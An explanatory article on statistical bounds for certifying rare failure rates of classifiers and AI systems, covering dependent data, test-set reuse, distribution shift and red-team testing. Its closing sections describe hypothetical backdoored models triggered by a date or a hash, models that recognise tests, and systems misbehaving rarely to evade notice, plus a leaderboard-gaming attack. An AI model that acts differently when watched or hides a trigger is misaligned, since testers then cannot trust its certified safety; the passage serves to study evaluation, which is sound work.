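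However, these miles included at least one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after a passing car struck them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. This doesn't suggest that the Waymo car was at fault, but the death still counts in the comparison because the rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to 435 million, and with two it rises to 578 million. Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

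Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Waymo publishes crash rates for five areas up to March 2026, with estimates for human drivers on similar streets. Over 220.6 million miles, its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 50. At 95% confidence, Waymo's rate is below 0.04 such crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 0.23 for human drivers.

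The results for single cities show how little a clean record can mean. In three of them, Waymo's cars had no crashes of this kind, and the company lists a 100% reduction for each. The upper limits are very different:

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes expected with human drivers | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's upper limit per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 7.8 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
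| Austin | 15.8 million | 2.7 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show, at 95% confidence, that Waymo's rate is below the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of a clean record.

Crashes of any severity are even more common. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered only about 50 million miles, but that was enough to show a clear difference. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

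The comparisons with human drivers have a labelling problem too. Waymo cites a government estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. It adjusts the human rate for injuries of any severity for this underreporting, but not the rate for serious injuries, so its advantage on serious injuries is probably slightly larger than it looks.

Waymo's total also combines miles driven by successive versions of its software. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a change meant to fix one fault can introduce another, and that only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. Without further assumptions, only the miles driven since the last change could count toward certifying the current version. Waymo's fleet now covers more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At 4 million miles a week, a single version would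 have to run unchanged and without a death for about 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

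## What if the examples are dependent or the test set is reused?

In the sample sizes so far, every labelled example counts as a separate piece of evidence, which is valid only if the examples are independent of one another and of the choice of classifier. Several messages from one user are not independent of one another. If someone tries a thousand filters on one test set and keeps the best, the choice of filter depends on the test examples.

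### Examples that fail together

Dependent examples often come in groups, such as rewordings of one request or messages from one user. The correlation ρ between errors in the same group measures the dependence. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the classifier gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong.

Correlated errors make the empirical error vary more from sample to sample. In groups of c examples, each example shares some of its variation with c − 1 others. This multiplies the binomial variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

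design effect = 1 + (c − 1)ρ

The number of examples divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. Suppose a test set has 10,000 messages, 50 from each of 200 users, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 · 0.2, or 10.8, so the messages count as roughly 930 independent ones. If the filter makes no errors, the limit at 95% confidence rises from 0.03% to about 0.3%. Other correlations give:

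| Correlation within a user's messages | Effective sample size | Limit after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 2,900 | 0.10% |
| 0.2 | 930 | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | 390 | 0.76% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.5% |

These limits are approximate because correlated errors don't follow a binomial distribution with a smaller sample size. The approximation is good when there are no test errors and ρ is known. For example, suppose the filter misclassifies 11 of the 50 messages from each affected user and none from anyone else, which makes ρ about 0.2. If the true error rate is 0.32%, about 1.5% of users are affected. A sample of 200 users will then include none of them about 5% of the time, which is the rate expected for a 95% limit.

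In practice ρ is unknown. Franco, Little and colleagues (2014) note in *Coverage Properties of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* that the estimated design effect is undefined when the sample contains no errors, so the tester then has to take ρ from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the filter. Estimating ρ from a sample with errors is also unreliable. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) simulated surveys with grouped samples in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*. When they used a simple estimate of the design effect, every kind of interval they tried, including the exact binomial one, contained the true proportion less often than it should.

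Language model benchmarks can have large design effects. Miller compared standard errors that allow for groups with ones that don't, using results from Anthropic's models. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages. Squaring the ratio gives the design effect:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Design effect | Effective sample size |
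|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |

Asking a model the same question several times also creates groups because the answers share the question's difficulty. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, reports that most evaluation results still appear without error bars.

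### Bounds that allow for dependence

A tester can avoid estimating ρ by treating each user as a single example, which counts as a failure if the filter errs on any of that user's 50 messages. If the tester draws the users independently, it doesn't matter how one user's messages are related. If none of the 200 users is a failure, then with 95% confidence at most 1.5% of all users would be failures, so the filter errs on at most 1.5% of messages. This limit is the same as the one for a correlation of 1, and it holds whatever the real correlation is. Labelling more messages from the same users doesn't lower it. Labelling one message from each of 10,000 users would lower it to 0.03% if the filter made no errors.

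A time series has no natural groups, but observations far apart may be almost independent. Mixing conditions make this precise with a coefficient β(a), which measures how much the past can still affect observations a steps later. If a tester keeps only every a-th message, the n remaining messages behave like an independent sample, except that the chance of a false certificate rises by up to (n − 1) · β(a). Keeping every 50th of 10,000 messages leaves 200, and if the classifier makes no errors on them, the limit on its failure rate is 1.5%. Guaranteeing that the chance of a false certificate stays below 6%, instead of the 5% for independent messages, would require β(50) to be below 0.005%. Testers can rarely verify that, so in practice they assume it.

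Martingale bounds need no assumption about how the dependence fades. Before each message arrives, the filter has some probability of failing on it, given everything that has happened so far. The difference between the actual result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and this probability averages zero at every step, however the messages depend on each other. Sums of such differences are called martingales, and they stay close to zero much as sums of independent differences do. If the filter makes no errors on 10,000 messages, then with 95% confidence these probabilities average at most 0.03%.

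This is consistent with the limit of 1.5% for the same 10,000 messages because the two limits apply to different quantities. Suppose the filter always fails on 1.5% of users and never on the rest. Each user's first message then has a 1.5% chance of causing an error. If the filter classifies that message correctly, it is certain to classify the user's other 49 correctly too, so the chance of an error given the earlier results averages 0.03% over the 50 messages. The martingale bound covers the circumstances that arose during the test, whereas an operator usually wants to know about new users.

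### Tokens as data points

The same distinction matters for the bounds on language models in Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Each token in a document depends on the ones before it, so tokens are not independent examples. Documents are closer to independent, but there are far fewer of them. Lotfi and colleagues applied Azuma's inequality, the martingale version of Hoeffding's bound, to each possible model and combined the results with a union bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, a model with prior weight P and m tokens, with confidence 1−δ,

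average expected loss in the contexts seen ≤ training loss + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

The right-hand side is the usual square-root bound with tokens in place of independent examples. The left-hand side is the loss averaged over the tokens that could have come next at each position in the training data, with the preceding text held fixed. The bound therefore covers new continuations of the training contexts, but not the loss on new text, where the contexts are also new.

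Counting tokens makes it possible to cover much larger models. The Amber dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens. At two bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 takes about 14 billion bits to describe, which adds roughly 6 percentage points to the limit. If documents averaged 1,000 tokens and each counted as one example, the penalty would be about 32 times as large and the bound would be vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues obtained these upper limits on how often the model's top choice for the next token is wrong:

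| Compressed model | Limit on next-token error |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 58.3% |

The largest model has a higher limit than the 7-billion-parameter one because its longer description adds about 20 points.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity they bound is still informative, because most contexts allow many continuations and a model can't predict new ones just by memorising the originals. They approximated this quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, because the accuracy figures cover only four sizes and almost any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly with accuracy. The argument about memorising is better, but it doesn't make the bound apply to new documents.

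### Choosing the best of K

Reusing a test set causes a different problem, even if all its examples are independent. Suppose a developer has K filters, all fixed before anyone drew the held-out set, and certifies one that makes no errors on it. The developer has to divide δ among the K filters, as when choosing from a fixed list on training data. The limit after a clean test on m examples then rises from ln(1/δ)/m to

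true error ≤ ln(K/δ) / m

At 95% confidence, ln(K/δ) is 3.0 for one filter and 9.9 for 1,000, so certifying a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 9,900 error-free examples instead of 3,000. The same calculation applies to choosing among 1,000 thresholds for a single filter, but fewer examples are usually needed because neighboring thresholds make nearly the same errors.

A developer with 9,900 examples could instead use 6,900 to choose a filter and save the other 3,000 for a final test. If the chosen filter makes no errors on those 3,000, the limit is the same 1 in 1,000, no matter how the developer used the 6,900 or how many filters they tried on them. The filter also needs to be perfect on only 3,000 examples, not all 9,900. For rare failures, keeping an untouched final test set is usually better.

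### When earlier results guide the next choice

The formula with ln K assumes that the list of filters was fixed before testing. Usually, though, a developer tests one filter, looks at the score and uses it to build the next. Blum and Hardt explain in *The Ladder* (2015) that the later filters then depend on the test set, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

The union bound now has to cover every filter the developer might have built, one for each possible sequence of earlier scores. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so ten scores can form about 10^40 sequences. The natural logarithm of that number is 92, compared with 2.4 for a fixed list of eleven filters. If the eleventh filter makes no errors on those examples, the limit on its failure rate is 0.95% instead of 0.05%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives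 the general rule that if earlier results reveal k bits about the data, the failure probability of the next analysis can grow by a factor of up to 2^k.

Reusing a test set can make the measured error too low in practice, as well as invalidating the proof. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on competitions that publish a score for each submission. A participant submits many random lists of labels, keeps those with an error of 50% or less, and combines them by majority vote. By chance, the lists that are kept match the hidden labels slightly more than half the time, on average, so the majority vote tends to match them more often than a single list does.

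With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would have an error of about 47%, and the combined list about 39%. The square-root bound for 1,001 submissions fixed in advance would put the combined list's true error at 42% or less, but that list is wrong half the time on new examples.

An honest developer can produce the same effect by accident. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. The analyst took the seemingly sensible precaution of keeping only features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these features had an accuracy above 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

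### Revealing less about the test set

Since the danger comes from what the developer learns about the test set, a tester can reduce it by revealing less. Suppose the tester answers only "pass" or "fail", and testing ends at the first pass. A developer who reaches the twentieth filter has learned only that the first nineteen failed. Only one sequence of answers leads there, so, apart from any random choices by the developer, the twentieth filter was determined before testing began. The bound for K attempts therefore uses ln(K/δ) again, even though each filter depends on earlier results. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general version that allows a limited number of informative answers. The argument fails if the developer also sees which messages the filter got wrong.

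They also propose a "reusable holdout", which gives more detailed answers. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares a classifier's average result on the training set with its result on the hidden held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. In the simulation with unrelated features, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy.

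However, the simulation used less cautious settings than the proof requires. For 100 classifiers, a tolerance of five percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out examples with the smallest budget. With that budget, the guarantee covers only the answers given before the first classifier that noticeably overfits. Giving each classifier its own fresh test set would take only about 166,000 examples in total. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use.

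The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy for competitions, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by at least a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a step of five percentage points, the score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. A short record of when the score improved, and to what value, is enough to reconstruct all the feedback, so the number of possible feedback sequences stays small.

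For a suitable step, the Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The guarantee is still loose, requiring about 50,000 examples to ensure that the best score is within ten points of the truth with 1,000 submissions and a step of five points. It also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder is useful for ranking submissions, but a tester who wants to certify a failure rate below 1% would do better with fresh data.

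### Calibrating a threshold

After training, a developer often has to choose how suspicious a message must look before the filter blocks it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold on a list, the hypothesis is that its error rate is above the target. If the calibration data are sufficiently inconsistent with that hypothesis, the threshold passes the test and is safe to use. Testing each of N thresholds at level δ/N lets the developer choose among the passing thresholds for any reason.

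If the developer can guess in advance which thresholds are safest, fixed-sequence testing avoids splitting δ among them. It starts with the threshold believed safest and tests each one in order at the full δ, stopping at the first failure. It can therefore certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test. The true error rates and the order determine which threshold that is, and neither depends on the calibration data, so it passes with probability at most δ, however many thresholds follow it.

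Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmful messages and wants a filter that misses at most 1 in 1,000. The strictest threshold blocks nearly everything, so testing starts there. A threshold tested at the full δ of 5% passes if the filter misses at most four of the messages, whereas dividing δ among 1,000 thresholds would require the filter to miss none.

The developer has to fix the order without looking at the calibration data, and a bad order can end the search early. For missed messages, testing thresholds from lowest to highest works well, because raising the threshold can only add misses. But the share of blocked messages that are harmless can rise and fall as the threshold changes. Priye and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing within each category of comment, so they divide δ only among the categories, not among the thresholds.

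*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for deciding when a language model should answer a question and when it should abstain. The method uses the largest uncertainty threshold at which the binomial bound on the error rate is below the target. That bound covers one threshold fixed in advance. The stated confidence also holds if the search goes through the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. If the search continues past failures and takes the largest threshold that passes anywhere on the list, the binomial bound alone does not guarantee that confidence.

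### Testing that stops early

A tester who checks results as they arrive and extends the test after an error is also more likely to issue a false certificate. For a target of 1 in 1,000, allowing one extension raises the chance from 5% to 7.6%, as the previous section showed. Allowing up to three extensions, to 7,752 examples with three errors, raises it to about 11%.

Ray and Thakkar point out that Hoeffding and Wilson bounds are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. Their method uses confidence sequences, which are limits that hold simultaneously at every sample size with confidence 1−δ, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason.

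One way to construct such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the filter's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 1 in 1,000. The gambler gains a little money each time the filter is correct and loses some each time it makes an error. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000 or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore certify with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 as soon as the gambler has $20.

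If the gambler spreads the initial dollar evenly over all error rates between zero and 1 in 1,000, the numbers of examples required are:

| Errors so far | Sample size fixed in advance | Stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 4,742 | about 6,900 |
| 2 | 6,294 | about 8,900 |

A test that can be stopped at any time needs about 40% to 50% more examples in each case. But the tester doesn't have to decide beforehand how many errors to allow, and an error only lengthens the test.

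### Reused benchmarks and leaked questions

Researchers reused the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for about a decade, often adjusting their networks according to the scores. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested such networks on new images, collected from the same sources by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The error of the best CIFAR-10 network rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, far above the upper limit of 1.9% from the original test set.

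If reuse had caused the drop, later networks should have lost the most accuracy, because researchers had more earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues found that later networks tended to lose less. The ranking of the networks barely changed, and each percentage point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which is a change in the distribution. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy on ImageNet returned almost to its original level.

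Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason reuse can do so little harm is that researchers who check only whether a new classifier clearly beats the previous best learn about as little as they would from the Ladder. They also found little overfitting to the public part of the test set in a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions.

This evidence is reassuring for comparing classifiers but not for certifying that failures are rare. The new CIFAR-10 test set has only 2,000 images, so its results are uncertain by about plus or minus one percentage point. Reuse could have lowered the measured error by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to detect with a test set this small. A difference of that size hardly matters when ranking networks with error rates between 2% and 15%, but it would invalidate a certified failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

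With language models, test questions and their answers can also leak into the training data. Suppose 2,700 of 3,000 test questions leaked and the model memorized their answers. Only the other 300 questions then provide evidence about performance on new ones, so a perfect score puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1% instead of 0.1%. Outsiders usually can't tell which questions leaked, because they can't search the training data. The safest remedy is to write new questions after training has ended and keep them private until the test. Even then, the training data may contain close variants of the new questions, so whoever writes them has to check for near-duplicates as well as exact copies.

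### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. In the ten-fold version, a developer divides the data into ten parts, or folds, trains a classifier on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Each fold is a fair test, but of a slightly different classifier. With 10,000 examples and no errors, the limit on any one classifier's failure rate is 0.30%, because each is tested on only 1,000 examples.

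The binomial formula gives 0.03% for a single test on 10,000 examples, but it doesn't apply to the pooled folds because they are dependent. Each example helps to test one classifier and to train the other nine.

In an extreme case, each fold holds one example. Suppose the labels are coin flips, 0 or 1, and a learning method adds up its training labels and always predicts 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. If the sum of all the labels is even, leaving out a 0 leaves an even sum and leaving out a 1 leaves an odd one, so every prediction is correct. If the sum of all the labels is odd, every prediction is wrong. Cross-validation therefore gives an error of 0% half the time and 100% the other half, but the true error is always 50%. Each test has a 50% chance of finding an error, but the tests all give the same result, so 10,000 of them provide no more evidence than one.

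A union bound over ten folds is valid for any learning method. Using δ/10 for each fold raises the limit from 0.30% to 0.53%. The higher limit holds for all ten classifiers at once, and therefore for their average error.

Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999) showed that cross-validation is nevertheless more accurate than testing on a single fold. They considered a classifier that labels each new example using one of the ten trained classifiers, picked at random. For nearly every learning problem, the cross-validation estimate of this classifier's error has a smaller variance than the estimate from one fold. But they didn't show how much smaller, so their result doesn't justify treating the folds as one large test set.

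A developer can't reliably measure the improvement from the data either. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. The variance depends partly on how strongly errors in different folds are correlated, and a single run doesn't provide enough information to estimate this correlation.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani showed that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error over many possible training sets than to the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. They also found that the usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow. Their nested version of cross-validation, which repeats the procedure inside each training set to estimate the uncertainty, gave wider intervals that contained the true error about as often as intended in many of their examples.

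As with any held-out test, bounding the failure rate of a classifier retrained on all the data also requires a limit on how often its predictions differ from those of the classifiers tested.

Blum, Kalai and Langford also proposed progressive validation, which avoids the problem of dependent folds. The developer tests the current classifier on one new example, adds that example to the training data, retrains, and repeats. Because each classifier is tested on an example it hasn't been trained on, the results satisfy the conditions for a martingale bound. The guarantee for the average error of all the classifiers is as strong as for an ordinary test on the same number of examples. The last classifier is trained on almost all the data and is probably better than that average, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

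## Does the bound hold when the inputs change?

Dependent examples and reused test sets weaken the evidence about the distribution they came from, but even a perfect sample from one distribution gives no information about the failure rate on another unless an assumption connects the two. Lamb and colleagues say that a certificate for one of their safety judges holds only while the monitored model, its system prompt, its settings and the mix of user prompts stay the same. If the company updates the monitored model, the judge needs a new certificate even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

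### How far the error rate can rise

Suppose a filter's messages came from D during testing and come from D′ in use. Suppose also that every message keeps its correct label, and that no message is more than B times as likely under D′ as under D. Adding up the probabilities of the messages that the filter gets wrong gives

new true error = Σ D′(x) ≤ Σ B · D(x) = B · old true error

If no message becomes more than B times as common, the error rate can grow at most B-fold. It grows by the full factor if the messages that became B times as common are exactly the ones the filter gets wrong. When B is 10,000, a failure rate of 1 in a million can become 1 in 100.

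| Largest increase, B | New failure rate, if the old one was at most 1 in a million | Error-free old examples needed to certify 1 in 1,000 on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 10 | at most 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | at most 1 in 100 | 30 million |
| 1 million | no limit | 3 billion |

No method that takes its labels only from old messages can reliably work with fewer. The earlier argument about two worlds with opposite labels on some region still applies, but a region with probability p in the new traffic may have a probability of only p/B in the old, so the number of old messages needed is at least about B · ln(1/δ)/p. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) proves a similar result for a related problem, in which an operator has logs from one rule for assigning requests to language models and wants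 to certify how often a different rule would exceed a cost budget. In the family of cases in the paper, the number of log entries needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio between the two rules' probabilities.

B can be large without a dramatic change in the world. If a company certifies a filter on all its users and then sells it to a customer whose messages resemble those of one user in 10,000, B can be 10,000. Even careful attempts to reproduce a distribution can fail. The best network's error nearly tripled on the CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. If a change in the mix of images caused all of that rise, some kinds of image must have become nearly three times as common.

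Without a limit on B, the old certificate implies nothing. A filter might fail on every message in some format that never occurred during testing. If all the new messages use that format, the error rate goes from zero to 100%. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, handle such inputs with a separate term. For a single classifier, one version of their theorem becomes

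new true error ≤ B · old true error + s

where s is the share of new inputs that the old distribution never produces, and B covers only the rest. With an old error of 1 in 100,000, a B of 10 and 0.1% of messages in an entirely new language, the limit is 0.11%, and nearly all of it comes from the new language.

Another version of the bound replaces B with an average. If w(x) is the ratio D′(x)/D(x), the new error is at most √(average of w² over old messages) × √(old error) + s. With an average square of 100 and an old error of 1 in a million, the bound is 1% plus s. This version can still be useful when a few ratios are enormous, but it uses the square root of the old error, which is much larger than the error itself when the error is small.

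The correct label for a message can change too. If a company tightens its policy on medical advice, a message that counted as harmless last month may count as harmful now, even if users write exactly as before. The rules above then no longer hold unless B also limits how much more common each combination of message and label becomes.

### Reweighting the old test

A tester who knows the ratio w(x) for every message, not just its maximum B, can turn an old test set into a new one. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this by rejection sampling, keeping each old example with probability w(x)/B and discarding the rest. On average, m/B of the m examples remain. They are an i.i.d. sample from the new distribution, so the binomial bound applies to them.

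Suppose 90% of the old messages are in English and 10% in Spanish, and the new traffic is half and half. Each English message then has a weight of 0.56 and each Spanish one a weight of 5, so B is 5. From a test set of 10,000, rejection sampling keeps all 1,000 or so Spanish messages and a ninth of the English ones, about 2,000 in total. If the filter makes no errors on those, the limit on its failure rate on the new traffic is 0.15%. The B-fold rule gives the same limit if the filter makes no errors on all 10,000. Rejection sampling does better when the filter has made errors on English messages, because it discards most of those messages.

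The more common approach keeps every example and multiplies each error by its weight. Uneven weights make the resulting average less stable, which reduces the effective sample size, much as correlated errors do:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size in the example is 3,600. *FOSSIL* (2025) presents this as the number that replaces n in generalization bounds, but it is too optimistic for rare failures. After a clean test, the rule of three with 3,600 examples would give a limit of 0.083%. Suppose a filter makes no errors in English and errs on 0.2% of Spanish messages, which makes its new failure rate 0.1%. It has a 13.5% chance of passing the test of 10,000 without an error, and whenever it does, the 0.083% limit is below its true failure rate. The effective sample size describes the variance of an average, but the chance of missing a rare failure depends on how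 thinly the old sample covered the inputs where the failure occurs. In this example, the safe replacement for n is 2,000.

Weights quickly become uneven when inputs differ in many ways at once. Suppose messages have 20 independent yes-or-no features, and the share of messages with each one rises from 50% to 60%. Then B is 38, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 4,600. With 200 such features, B is about 7 quadrillion, and the effective sample size is about four.

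In practice a tester also has to estimate the weights, usually by comparing unlabelled old and new messages. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), earlier work found that such corrections can vary widely and depend heavily on the estimation method, even for seemingly minor shifts. Park and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by giving each weight a range and using the worst combination of weights within those ranges. They tested this on image classifiers that may name several labels and fail if the right one isn't among them. Across nine shifts, some in the mix of images and others from artificial distortions, their method kept the failure rate below its 10% target, while a standard method that ignored the shift did not. But the ranges depend on the assumption that the two distributions vary smoothly, which the data can't confirm.

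### Measuring the distance between old and new

For a language model's inputs, nobody can write down the weights. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, looked for a bound that needs only labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from many people's email and now has to work for a new user. For every classifier h in a class H, they prove that

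new error of h ≤ old error of h + Δ + λ

Here Δ is the largest change, from old to new inputs, in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. The term λ is the smallest value that the old and new errors of a single classifier in H can add up to. Call the classifier that achieves it h*. The proof takes three steps:

1. On new inputs, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs.
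2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on old inputs plus Δ.
3. On old inputs, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their old errors add up to.

Adding these together gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

Disagreements don't depend on labels, so a tester can estimate Δ from unlabelled messages, but the sampling error is large. For filters that compare a weighted sum of ten features with a threshold, the theorem allows 60 percentage points for this error at 95% confidence, even with 10,000 old and 10,000 new messages. The lemma behind the theorem requires only half of that. The estimate is also hard to compute, because it requires the best possible classifier for telling old messages from new ones. A search that finds a worse classifier underestimates the difference between the two distributions, and the result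 is no longer an upper bound.

The term λ is a more basic obstacle because, as Germain and colleagues point out, estimating it takes labelled examples from both distributions. Researchers usually assume that it is small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows with a simple example what can happen when it isn't. In terms of a filter, suppose that the old messages have suspicion scores of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, and are all harmless. The new messages have scores of 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, and are all harmful. H consists of thresholds on the score. The scores interleave so closely that Δ is only about 2%, and no message has changed its label, because none appears in both sets. Yet a filter that flags nothing has an error of zero on the old messages and 100% on the new ones.

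A developer who sees the old labels and the new scores can't distinguish this case from one where the new messages are harmless too. So no algorithm can guarantee a low error in both cases, however it uses the unlabelled data. The same paper proves that reweighting the training data can greatly improve a classifier in one case and make it much worse in another, even when the available data look the same in both.

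A tester with 3,000 labelled new messages could use them to check whether the bound still holds, but could also test the filter on them directly. The theory is more useful for deciding whether old data are worth training on than for certifying the filter's failure rate.

### People who search for failures

If an attacker keeps sending a wording that makes up a billionth of ordinary traffic, B is a billion for the attacker's messages. Multiplying any realistic certificate for ordinary traffic by a billion gives a bound above 1, which places no limit on the failure rate.

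A tester can, however, certify a filter against a fixed way of attacking it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a red team, a group that attacks a system in order to test it, as a process that produces inputs at random. If D is the distribution of those inputs, M(x) is what the system does with input x, and C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, then the quantity of interest is

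Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D

This is an ordinary failure rate, and it can be above zero even if the red team has never succeeded. Suppose the red team is a language model that writes attacks from fixed instructions, starting afresh each time. If 3,000 attacks all fail, then with 95% confidence at most 1 in 1,000 attacks of this kind would succeed. Even at that rate, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

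Human attackers learn from each attempt, so their attempts aren't independent. A tester can treat a whole campaign, such as one person trying for a week, as a single example. If 300 people drawn at random from some pool all fail, at most 1% of such campaigns would succeed. If a campaign succeeds and the developers retrain the system to resist that attack, the tester has to start the count again.

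The bound holds only for attackers who search for inputs the way the red team did. The Alignment Research Center notes that users may try inputs the red team never considered or put more resources into the search, and that people often get around the safeguards of new AI systems soon after release.

Testing on a very broad distribution would include every possible attack, but it would make B enormous. A message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms. If the tester draws messages uniformly from these, and an attacker always sends the same one, B is 10^470. Alignment Research Center notes that uniformly random inputs will include any catastrophic ones that exist, but that these may be highly unrealistic. It suggests intermediate distributions, such as ordinary inputs with added noise or inputs that another AI system has modified.

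### Systems that recognise a test

Some systems might behave differently because they recognise a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it concludes that 2032 has arrived, and then does something completely different. Developers could measure a failure rate of zero in every test before 2032, and the binomial bound would be correct for the inputs tested, but the failure rate could still be 100% a few years later.

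Changing the dates on the test documents might not help, because a capable model could notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president, and work out that it is in a test. Hilton suggests randomising many such details in the hope that some combination would convince the model. But a convincing combination may be far too improbable for sampling to find, so Hilton wants methods that estimate such small probabilities from the model's internals. A trigger could also be deliberately hard to produce. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of digits that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A model that misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with a long run of zeros could pass any feasible search for failures.

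The 2032 model is imaginary, but recent language models partly have the ability it relies on. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that these models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that the written reasoning of some models mentions it. A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it, but test inputs must differ from real inputs in ways the model can detect. If real inputs have features that never appear in tests, there is no limit on B.

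Testers can remove this difference by sampling real traffic and labelling it afterwards. The model then cannot tell which inputs are tests, and the certificate covers use under the same conditions. A model that waits until 2032 to misbehave would still pass, and one that misbehaves at random might too. The Alignment Research Center points out that a system usually spends far longer in use than in training, so it could act harmfully at a constant rate low enough to escape notice at first. A model that fails on 1 in 10 million inputs has a 74% chance of passing a test of three million. Over a billion uses it would fail about 100 times, which is still within the certified rate of at most 1 in a million.

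The Alignment Research Center sees some hope of detecting a deceptive system by its mistakes. A system that tries to misbehave only outside tests will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it will fail tests more often than a harmless system. But if it misbehaves only on one particular input that the testers can't anticipate or construct, even a perfect estimate of its failure rate on their input distribution won't reveal the danger.

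### Retraining as the inputs drift

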